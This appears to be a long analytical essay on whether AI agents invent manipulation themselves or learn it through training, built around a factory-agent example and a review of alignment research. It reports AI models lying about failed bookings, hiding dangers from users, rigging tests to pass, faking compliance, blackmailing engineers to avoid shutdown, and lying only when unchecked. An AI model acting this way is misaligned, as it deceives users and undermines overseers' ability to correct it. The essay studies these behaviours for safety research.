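Soares starts from the claim that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would serve an AI's objective, that is a fact about the world, like the fact that urgent reports get a quick answer. Developers want the AI to be good at noticing and using helpful facts. It does this with general methods, such as simplifying a problem, looking at it from another angle, or finding out what causes a delay. An AI can learn all of these useful methods on problems where deception never comes up. As it gets better at combining them, more combinations will lead it to discover that deception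 would help.

The factory agent shows why this is hard to prevent. It lies because it looks for whatever is slowing it down, checks what has shortened similar delays, and then does that. Developers couldn't remove any of these steps without making the agent much less useful. Soares argues that training an AI to avoid obvious deception barely reduces its performance on ordinary tasks, but training it not to combine useful ideas in new ways would severely limit what it can do. "Whether training against manipulation lasts as agents improve" discusses whether a prohibition learned on obvious cases also covers new combinations.

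His argument also answers the 2021 participant's point that an AI which seemed to follow human wishes was unlikely to switch suddenly. Gradient descent changes a system in small steps, but those steps can improve a general method on hundreds of harmless problems, and the method can produce its first deception once it is fully developed. Anyone watching for slightly deceptive behaviour before then would have seen none.

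Soares sees two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could make it untrue that deception serves the AI's goals, so that an AI considering whether to deceive its operators would correctly decide against it. In the factory, they could subtract more than 23 from the agent's objective for a lie, or have technicians answer honest requests within an hour. Alternatively, developers could ensure that the AI never combines its ideas in a way that reveals that deception would help. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks it requires far more understanding of the AI's thinking than people expect. Developers would probably have to restrict which subjects it thinks about, and have experts review every new combination of ideas that sharply raised its predicted chance of success.

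Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that runs biology experiments, though he warns that the story is fanciful and that real AI systems won't think like that. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI in the story gets around its training by such an elaborate route when a more mundane one should be available. Soares called it a fine question and left it open. The question matters for the participant's side of the argument because, if mundane routes to deception exist, an AI may take them while it is still fairly weak, and developers will have a chance to notice. The factory agent's route is very mundane.

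Soares's argument also doesn't show how soon an AI would find the fact. Chess programs are extremely good at exploiting facts about chess, but none has determined whether White can force a win. It is much easier to discover that deceiving the technician would help, but developers can't tell from Soares's argument alone whether a particular deception is within reach of the system they are building.

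### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks these general methods will appear whether or not anyone aims for them. He defended this view in a longer conversation, also in September 2021, with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. They spent much of it discussing what Yudkowsky called "deep problem-solving patterns".

His analogy was a system that learns to drive red cars. Even if it has never driven a blue car, nobody could make it very good at driving red ones without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. Developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars. In the same way, he thought, a system that becomes good enough at difficult technical work will have most of what it needs to outwit people.

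He expected this because a hard problem contains many smaller problems, and an optimiser such as gradient descent is more likely to find a few patterns that fit together and work on all of them than a separate trick for each. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping flint and scheming against each other, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for building nuclear power stations, which natural selection had never rewarded.

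Yudkowsky also said that an AI would not sort its plans as people do, into honest work on the task and manipulation of the people nearby. A system that chooses outputs by their results treats both kinds of plan simply as outputs. The factory agent fits this description, since it scored both reports with the same formula.

Ngo cautioned that we will tend to lump different human abilities together as long as we don't understand how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might well assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Ngo thought that self-modelling, for example, was very hard for an AI to stumble on unless training pushed it in that direction. He expected that an AI which mostly answered questions would lack many of the traits needed for pursuing goals in the world, because training would have put little pressure on it to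 develop them.

Ngo's most useful question for understanding manipulation was how much extra reward an AI that designs microscopic machines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't acquire their abilities that way, and pointed again to nuclear power. Ngo answered that evolution had a special reason to produce general learners, because so little knowledge fits into the genome that each generation has to learn almost everything again. A neural network keeps what it has learned, so it is under less pressure to become general.

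The answer to Ngo's question depends on the agent. The engineering AI might gain nothing from a model of people. The factory agent already has one, because a technician controls the second machine. Any assistant that answers emails, negotiates or asks for approval also earns more reward when it predicts people well. So Ngo's doubt is a good reason to think that a narrowly technical AI might not discover manipulation, but a much weaker reason to think the same of the general-purpose agents that companies now sell.

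Ngo's broadest objection was that Yudkowsky let too much depend on one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky replied that it might look that way to someone who hadn't grasped the idea, which didn't settle the matter. But he claimed less than his tone implied. He repeatedly said that his conclusions held only "by default" and that very little was strictly impossible. He accepted that an AI might prove theorems far beyond human ability without pursuing goals in the world. He also described an engineering AI, made of countless shallow patterns, which never learned enough about the wider world to take people into account. He thought this was one of the more plausible lucky outcomes, though he didn't expect it.

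Yudkowsky put GPT-3 on the shallow side because it had memorised an enormous number of patterns and nobody could make it search more deeply, as they could with MuZero. Later language models can reason for much longer before they answer, which gives developers something like the adjustment GPT-3 lacked. It is still disputed how much of that reasoning is search in his sense.

Ngo came to take deception seriously, though partly for a different reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo later wrote with colleagues, argues that AGI systems trained like today's could learn to act deceptively because it earns them more reward. Deception learned this way would have been reinforced, so it wouldn't count as *de novo*.

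### How far ahead, and by what score

An agent that has an accurate world model and considers every option can still miss a manipulative plan if it doesn't look far enough ahead. If the factory agent plans only 1 hour ahead, it predicts 1 unit whichever report it sends. Over T hours, up to 24, the routine report yields T units and the false one yields 2T − 1, so lying gains T − 1 units. A fixed penalty of 10 units for lying would deter an agent that plans 10 hours ahead, but not one that plans 12 hours ahead.

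Ngo suggested that developers might get short-sighted agents automatically by training them where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky doubted this, recalling a language model called Transformer-XL, which he thought had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising and said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. An agent trained on hour-long tasks might therefore plan over a whole day, and its developers would have to measure how far ahead it plans.

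Searching more widely also exposes the agent to more of its model's mistakes. Suppose all 8,000 message sequences are really worth 24 units, but the agent's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking sequence will then have a predicted value of about 43, only because its error is the largest. A planner that is very confident in a strange plan may therefore have found a good strategy or just a large prediction error. The more options it compares, the more accurate its model must be to distinguish the two.

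Finally, the agent will carry out a manipulative plan only if the plan still scores higher than the alternatives after any penalty for the means. Suppose its evaluation subtracts 30 units for a false report. Its search can still produce the plan and predict 47 units, but the penalty reduces the score to 17, which is less than the routine report's 24. The agent therefore sends the routine report, and the technician doesn't hear from it until the next day. It has still invented a manipulative strategy without any reinforcement for it, as Yudkowsky said it could.

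## The case that strategies come from training

In the last example, a penalty of 30 units kept the factory agent honest. If the agent learned its behaviour through training, then training set that penalty and shaped which reports the agent thinks of sending and what it expects them to achieve. People who doubt Yudkowsky's claim can argue that if every part of a planner reflects what earned reward, its strategies should too, and an agent that never gained anything by manipulating people has little reason to start. The 2021 participant's "if it is rewarding" is a short version of this argument.

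### What reward does to an agent

Alexander Turner, whose power-seeking theorems Thorstad criticised, gives a well-known statement of the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that an agent trained with reward will probably not end up mainly wanting reward. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly becomes keener on pizza and friends. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward changes how the agent thinks.

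He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens routines for spotting and grasping trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but no reward has strengthened a thought about pressing it.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict this. Turner replies that the theorems require conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as very thorough exploration. A real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, even someone who had never tried cocaine would travel across the world to get it.

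Turner's essay is about what agents come to want. Turning it into an argument against Yudkowsky takes four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the behaviour and thinking that led to it.
2. The plans an agent considers therefore resemble plans that have worked.
3. What the agent values also reflects what earned it reward.
4. So an agent that has never earned reward by manipulating people will rarely think of doing it, and won't favour the idea if it does.

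### Learning to plan

The main objection to this argument, raised by Soares, is that an agent can learn general methods on harmless problems and then use them to deceive. Suppose an agent trains on ten kinds of task, one of which is planning delivery routes, and earns reward in 100 episodes of each. Reward can strengthen a trick that works only on delivery routes at most 100 times. A routine that finds the slowest step and shortens it can help with all ten kinds of task, so reward can strengthen it up to 1,000 times. Turner similarly argues that a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts of reward more than any skill that only one task needs.

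The routine may lead the agent to send the false urgent report when the slowest step depends on a technician, even if none of the ten tasks involves influencing anyone.

A defender of the argument can answer that the routine may not carry over to people. Turner thinks training changes a network most easily along the lines of concepts it already has. If you already run from wolves and then a bear frightens you, you may learn to run from large furry animals. Similarly, an agent with the concept "slow step" might apply its routine to a technician, while an agent with the concept "slow step in a computer program" would not. Developers couldn't tell these agents apart by their rewards if both had trained only on programs.

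Turner also has to explain why a clever robot wouldn't press its own reward button. He answers that the robot would decide against it because it predicts that pressing the button would make it care about the button and put away less trash. But this robot is judging an act it has never tried by its predicted results, which is what Yudkowsky's claim requires.

Suppose the robot's supervisor switches it off at six unless she thinks there is still trash in the car park. The robot predicts that if it falsely reports some, it will get another hour to clean the corridors. The same reasoning that led it to reject the button now favours lying, unless training has also given it a motive not to mislead her. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, says in a footnote that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in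 ways it didn't endorse. He calls this convergent power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

So someone can accept nearly everything Turner says about an agent's goals and still agree with Yudkowsky that the agent could find new ways to achieve them. Turner added in a 2023 note that the essay addresses methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent has no world model. He had looked at a few methods that do use a world model and thought the key lessons applied there too, though he expected the choice of method to affect which values an agent acquires. Guo and colleagues' simulated robot is a clear exception, because it was built to pursue reward.

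### Which plans come up

The claim that past rewards shape which plans an agent considers is harder to rebut. People don't choose by ranking every possible plan. Someone who is short of rent money may think about overtime, a loan or selling a bicycle without ever considering robbing a neighbour. Values influence choices partly by affecting which plans come to mind. An agent that cared about honesty might never search for the most effective lie.

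An agent that considers only a few plans can still be unsafe, depending on which plans they are. If training shaped the process that suggests them, that process will favour plans that have worked before, but it won't necessarily favour a plan just because it would work.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary hospital system. A language model suggests N plans for an operation, a classifier trained on past plans estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope think that making the system more powerful by increasing N would produce plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. If the system's goal were to avoid lawsuits, one might expect it to blackmail the hospital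 into cancelling all surgery, but a blackmail plan wouldn't score best because it contains few of the simple features that made past plans look safe.

The system can also miss a plan that the language model rarely suggests, as the factory agent did when its search was small.

But the hospital system's classifier only measures how closely a plan resembles past plans, so the system isn't an agent that models the consequences of plans. A world model would predict that successful blackmail would stop the hospital operating, leaving no operations to be sued over. An evaluation that counted only lawsuits would then give blackmail a very high score.

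A planner can also build a plan one step at a time. Suppose a manipulative plan has three steps, and the agent thinks of each one with probability 0.01. Finding the plan takes a million attempts on average if the agent can only judge complete plans, but only about 300, or 100 per step, if it can recognise each correct step as progress. The better an agent is at judging half-finished plans, the less its training history limits what it can find. Belrose and Pope's example is therefore good evidence about systems that generate and filter whole plans, but much weaker evidence about agents that build plans step by step and predict where they lead.

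### Which goals training produces

The reply to Gallow's random goals left open which goals training produces. Belrose and Pope mainly argue against one answer, which they take from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). According to this answer, training should, other things equal, be more likely to produce a schemer, which is an AI that performs well in training so that it can gain power later. The reason given is that a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, while an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals.

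Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary learning. They give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Such networks learn to add new numbers, even though nearly every function that fits the examples gives wrong answers elsewhere. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect them to fail. In other work they cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases. Many of these were close to a network found by ordinary training, which was right 98.5% of the time. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, and a count of the possibilities leaves this out.

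This is another reason not to use the shares in the approval example as forecasts. But it is a weaker objection to claims about a particular planner. The factory agent has one objective, and finding that lying would serve it didn't require counting goals.

The evidence about learning can also support Yudkowsky. An agent that has learned to increase output and generalises well may lie in new situations where lying is the way to increase output. An agent that had only memorised its training tasks might be useless in those situations, but it would be less likely to invent a lie. Researchers also spent years finding methods that made networks generalise well, so their success doesn't show that training will produce honest agents without similar effort.

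A more careful approach counts only goals that fit the training. Let C be the set of goals that would have earned an agent full reward in training, and let w(g) be the probability that training produces goal g. In a new situation,

P(agent manipulates) = sum of w(g) over the goals in C that manipulation serves best

This assumes that the agent has a goal from C, keeps it in the new situation and acts on it. Belrose and Pope doubt that the word "goal" usually refers to something separate inside an agent. They think it is a way of describing patterns in the agent's behaviour.

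Suppose that throughout the factory agent's training, technicians answered every report immediately, so a false report never gained the agent anything. Four goals fit this training equally well. The weights here are invented.

| Goal | w | Favours a useful lie that nobody will check? |
|---|---|---|
| Increase output by any means | 0.45 | Yes |
| Increase output without false reports | 0.30 | No |
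| Follow the reporting manual | 0.20 | No |
| Increase output without false reports that someone will check | 0.05 | Yes |

If technicians become slow and stop checking reports, the agent lies with probability 0.5. To prevent this, its developers could add training episodes in which lying would increase output but someone always checks the report and penalises the lie. An agent that increased output by any means would now lose reward, so C no longer includes that goal. If the other three goals keep their relative weights, the probability of an unchecked lie falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. More such episodes can't remove the remaining 9%, because an agent that avoids all false reports and an agent that avoids only checked ones behave the same way when every report is checked.

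### Rewards that see only behaviour

That gap exists because the reward depends only on what the agent visibly does, so a penalty for lying can have the same effect as a penalty for getting caught.

Suppose a false report earns the factory agent 23 extra units if nobody checks it and costs the agent 100 if somebody does. If technicians check 90% of reports at random, lying earns on average

0.1 × 23 − 0.9 × 100 = −87.7

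and training should discourage it. But suppose technicians check every report during the day and none at night, and the agent can see the clock. Every lie at night now earns 23, so training favours being honest only by day. A planner might discover this without ever having lied at night. It only has to combine what it has learned about penalties with what it knows about the technicians' hours.

Developers could stage some nights that only look unsupervised and penalise the agent for any lies it tells on them. But the agent may learn to recognise the staged nights instead of learning not to lie, just as a driver fined by a hidden speed camera may learn where the cameras are.

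Overseers, however, don't have to catch every lie, as long as the agent can't find a pattern in what they miss. With these numbers, random checks on 19% of reports would remove the agent's incentive to lie. Overseers could also use AI assistants to keep up with a more capable agent, if they had good reason to trust the assistants. An agent might still lie if it became certain that nobody was checking, but developers may be able to avoid creating that situation.

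Developers could also base reward on what happens inside the network, for example by penalising signs that the agent represents its own statement as false. If those signs were reliable, the penalty would remove much of the difference between not lying and not getting caught. The agent might instead learn to mislead people without producing the signs, but that would probably be harder than evading a check on its behaviour alone.

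### Manipulation without scheming

An agent can manipulate people without being a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith lists three prerequisites for scheming:

- The AI has situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is in training.
- It has a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training responds to the results of an action.
- It concludes that earning reward in training will serve this goal, in particular by giving it or other AIs more power.

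The factory agent needs none of these to file a false report. If an episode lasts 24 hours, the agent benefits from the lie within that time and doesn't have to know anything about training. So good reasons to doubt that AI systems will scheme are not reasons to doubt that they will manipulate people in everyday work. Those reasons matter more for an agent that deceives its developers for months to keep them from changing its goals.

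Carlsmith is uncertain whether training would give an AI goals that extend that far into the future. Goals don't have time limits by default. An AI with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. But if it spends those five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it will earn less reward, and training will discourage that tendency.

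Developers can also test for long-term goals directly. If an AI has learned to collect gold coins, they can offer it more coins after the episode ends if it gives up some now, and penalise it for accepting. The test is more useful before the AI understands its training, because afterwards it might refuse the offer just to avoid being changed.

One of Carlsmith's thought experiments gives some support to the view that training shapes values. An altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars, which he plans to give away. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain so that he becomes more likely to repeat whatever made him stack bricks better than expected. Carlsmith finds it plausible that he would learn to love stacking bricks, even though he only agreed for the money. Similarly, an agent that is honest only to earn its developers' trust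 would still have its honest habits reinforced, and it might come to value honesty. Carlsmith is unsure how far this would go, since some of the original values could survive.

### Approving one step at a time

If agents learn the strategies that reward reinforces, developers can try to keep later rewards from reinforcing manipulation. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards can reinforce an early step. *MONA* trains each step only on

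r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward for that step and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

For example, suppose the factory agent can write a false note on Monday saying that the manager has complained about delays. Writing it costs 1 unit. On Tuesday, the agent asks a technician to switch on the second machine, which is worth 20 units. He agrees with probability 0.9 if he has read the note and 0.5 if he hasn't. Over both days, the agent can expect

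with the note: 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17

without it: 0.5 × 20 = 10

Ordinary training would therefore tend to reinforce writing the note. With *MONA*, Tuesday's success doesn't affect the training of Monday's step. If the overseer sees no use for the note, the note scores −1 and the agent learns to leave it out. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know what the note is for, so the method is useful against strategies that people can't understand.

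But if the overseer believes the note is true and expects it to help, they may estimate its benefit at (0.9 − 0.5) × 20 = 8. The note then scores 7, and training reinforces it. The agent could also learn to mislead the overseer about what a step will achieve, or to manipulate the technician within a single step. *MONA* accepts more risk of such single-step problems because they should be easier to handle than strategies spread over many steps.

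The method also limits what the agent can learn, so developers would sometimes lose good strategies along with manipulative ones. For example, an overseer who had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves might well have rejected the one that astonished the commentators.

*MONA* offers less protection if the agent plans *de novo*. It stops training from rewarding the agent for a plan's later results, but the agent may have learned to plan in other ways, for example by predicting text about people who plan. The overseer's approval could also teach it to look ahead, because that approval rewards steps that will be useful later. The agent would have no reason to write the note if training taught it to care only about the score of its current step, but if it came to care about the week's output instead, it could predict that the note would help. The score of −1 would discourage the agent from writing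 the note again if it did so during training, but would have no such effect if it first thought of the note after training had ended.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that training built the agent and that a planner can do something new. *Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) describes the remaining dispute with a distinction much like Dennett's between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. A process can select behaviour for its results, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, or an agent can choose behaviour by predicting what will work, as a hacker does. Selected behaviour often fails in new conditions, while an agent that predicts can adapt as far as its world model allows. Douglas counts AlphaZero and the evolved human talent for lying as mixtures of the two.

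One disagreement is about what reinforcement strengthens. If it mostly strengthens particular responses to particular situations, an agent that never earned reward by manipulating people is unlikely to start. But if it strengthens general routines for finding and removing obstacles, the agent may apply them to people. A commenter on Douglas's essay suggests that selection produces predictors when conditions are too complicated and varied for ready-made responses. Much office work is that complicated and varied. This is a reason to expect agents that do it well to have general routines, but it doesn't prove they will apply those routines to people.

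The other disagreement is about how far an agent's search can depart from its training. Yudkowsky's position is stronger if the agent has more computing power, which can help it find plans that training made unlikely, especially if it can evaluate partial plans. But searching harder won't make an agent choose a manipulative plan if its evaluation always heavily penalises misleading people, which supports the participant's position.

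The search for plans may not come from training. Looking back on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that he expected the most important AI systems to be language models combined with tools and other software. That software could prompt a model for a thousand plans and score each one by its predicted results, even though no reward had shaped this search. A model that is honest when it answers once might then produce a manipulative plan on its 700th attempt, and the software might select it.

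## What experiments with language models show

Language models have manipulated people in many experiments, though most of those people were simulated. All of these models had first learned from text that people wrote, which includes examples of manipulation. In later training, some researchers rewarded manipulation itself, and others rewarded another kind of cheating. In the remaining cases, there was no known reward for the manipulation.

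### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of direct reinforcement. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and adjusted the model towards the best rated and away from the worst.

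In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should book. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful that they hadn't done before. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. It told one transplant patient that missing a dose of medication wouldn't make a huge difference.

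The model learned manipulative behaviour within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because training explored only by random sampling and the model had behaved well almost everywhere at the start. They suspect that the method is good at picking up small differences between harmless replies that affect the rating. If so, a model can learn to manipulate without planning to, through small changes that each raise its rating slightly.

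A model can even learn which users to manipulate. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. In one comparison, a chef named Mateo confesses to shouting at his staff and his wife. If the notes describe him as independent, the model helps him look for the causes of his anger. If they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance. Reward is enough to explain this behaviour without assuming deliberate calculation, since treating the two groups differently earned the most approval.

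Adding examples of harmless behaviour as safety training did little to stop the manipulation, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, this led the model to steer users away from booking instead of lying about bookings. In one case, a user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After a tool failed, the model told the user that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start.

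This looks like what Yudkowsky predicted about patches, but the model need not have worked out a way around the filter. The filter removed lies from the data but missed subtler steering, which still earned approval. Steering had also appeared in training without a filter.

Williams and colleagues gave some models a private scratchpad to see how they reasoned. Some passages were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but the models mostly justified whatever training had rewarded. The study therefore shows that rewarding approval can produce manipulation, but it leaves open whether a model would discover manipulation by predicting its results. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often scored the manipulative models no worse than the original, which counts against the 2021 participant's confidence that designers would notice.

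### From cheating to deceiving

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model asked to write a program might make the test software report success regardless of what the program does. This doesn't directly manipulate anyone, so the model is being rewarded for an act related to manipulation rather than manipulation itself.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that learning to cheat in this way could lead to deception. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and fake compliance with safety rules. In one case, when asked about its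 goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to shutdown. It then wrote what it called a plausible lie about wanting to help people. The researchers say they never trained or told it to deceive.

In one experiment, researchers varied what they told a model about cheating during training. When told that cheating was allowed, the model still cheated, but it showed far less deception and sabotage afterwards. Strict warnings against cheating made its later behaviour worse.

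In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and told it about two ways to cheat. They then tested it in several invented situations. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will grow if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules. The researchers checked whether it would fabricate a violation to frame someone.

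A score from 0 to 1 combined ten measures, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose instructions called cheating acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

A likelier explanation for this is that the model has learned from human writing that people who break rules also tend to lie and betray others, so rewarding it for forbidden cheating makes it act more like that sort of person. The similarity between cheating and deception is hard to accept as the explanation, because the model cheats and earns reward for it with or without permission. Permission may also work more simply, by teaching the model to cheat only when told that it may. On either account, the deception doesn't have to start with the model discovering that deceiving people would be useful. But the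 lie about the servers does involve such reasoning, since the model connects admission with shutdown. A model might pick up a bad character from its training text and then plan how to act on it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission to cheat in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of cheating, even in a debate against it. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models trained without the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour. A model's stated opinion of an act is evidently a poor guide to what the model will learn from being rewarded for it.

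Other attempts have found less deception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, repeated Anthropic's experiments using models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that their models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes behaved badly elsewhere. Results varied widely between tests, and one small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave bad answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Contrary to Anthropic's result, the version of the instructions that asked for cheating produced the most misbehaviour on average. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error bars made this hard to interpret.

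Some of the misbehaviour also appeared before any reward. Golechha and colleagues trained four models on documents that described ways to cheat, and two of the models behaved measurably worse after this training alone.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, find cheats for themselves, without giving them descriptions of the cheats. Both models came to cheat often, but training caused essentially no increase in deception or sabotage on Anthropic's tests. The researchers also told a model during training that cheating was evil, to try to provoke the bad behaviour that Anthropic had seen, but it didn't appear. They think the models may have learned a set of tricks without learning to see themselves as cheats. They also suspect that documents describing "reward hacking" may teach a model to treat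 it as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character.

Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single cheat would work on every problem. GPT-OSS found one that did, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yudkowsky's argument requires an agent that keeps looking, however, and in unfamiliar environments these models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up, even when a better one was easy to find.

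*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini deceived people about tools and undermined oversight more often after training on cheating, but both scored 0% on the paper's main test of general bad behaviour. Training a model to cheat may therefore lead to similar acts without making it behave badly in general.

### A habit of never giving up

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that training environments may explain why models keep cheating even though developers keep closing the loopholes. Many environments may contain no realistic user to return to, so a model that has run out of legitimate ideas gets no reward for admitting it and learns to keep going. Environments that do simulate a user come from many different suppliers, who may disagree about when a model should give up. If they do, persistence is the only lesson that holds in all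 of them.

The other suggestion is that models train mostly on problems they nearly always fail, and that something functioning like desperation becomes active as they fail. If a desperate attempt eventually succeeds honestly, training strengthens the desperation along with the honest solution. The essay supports this with the experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Researchers told a model that it could write special answers to fit faulty tests. They discarded every solution containing such answers and trained a model on the honest ones, without the original instruction. That model still cheated far more than before.

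The essay presents all this as speculation, without direct evidence that the simulated users are poor. But the experiment matters for Yudkowsky's claim because it shows how training can make an act more likely without ever rewarding an example of it. If an agent has learned never to give up, and the only remaining obstacle is a person who has said no, it may pressure that person. It would do so because training strengthened its persistence, without comparing the results of pressure and patience. Researchers who found no manipulation in the agent's rewarded episodes could easily mistake this behavior for a *de novo* strategy.

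### Blackmail without a known reward

An early experiment from 2024 tried to test the instrumental argument directly. Its long prompt told Claude 2.1 that it was a model made by a fictional company, had it play games in which it collected gold coins, and then announced a safety evaluation. The evaluator loved four-leaf clovers and had said he would probably pass any model that mentioned them. In 3 of 100 answers, Claude reasoned in writing that lying about its goal and mentioning clovers to please him would serve that goal, and then did both. When it didn't reason in writing, it almost never mentioned clovers. But the prompt nearly spelled out the strategy, and more natural versions produced no such answers in 300 attempts.

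The best-known scenarios come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional firms and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of the company's own models, at 96%. Blackmail counts as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition and as coercion under Carroll and colleagues'.

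The scenarios can be criticized as contrived because they give the model a strong goal and then show it an unethical way to achieve it, so the model hardly has to search. A high rate of blackmail in such a scenario is weak evidence of how often agents would blackmail anyone at work. But Yudkowsky's claim is about whether an agent can arrive at such a strategy, so even a rare or artificial case could be evidence if the agent found the strategy by prediction.

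In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's rewards had encouraged the behaviour, either directly or as a side effect of training for other skills. They concluded that this was mostly not the cause, because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if the rewards were responsible. They think the main problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be likely to act.

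The researchers have two main pieces of evidence for this. First, in a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A name shouldn't affect how a planner behaves if its goal and situation stay the same. Second, training a model on large amounts of text, made up of documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and invented stories in which AIs behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail and didn't demonstrate any particular response to it.

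Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in three tests reduced its average misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. This suggests that the model's idea of what kind of character it is affects its choices more than seeing the right action does.

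In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and said that its later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. The company was studying its own models and has reasons to prefer a cause it can fix with better data, but the evidence about names is difficult to explain in any other way.

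According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. This result warrants some caution because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios with a similar structure.

### Changing what manipulation pays

A planner should manipulate more when the expected gain is larger. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six recent models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task, from bargaining to sorting email. Within each task, the scenarios varied in how far the instructions allowed manipulation, what the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation was needed to succeed.

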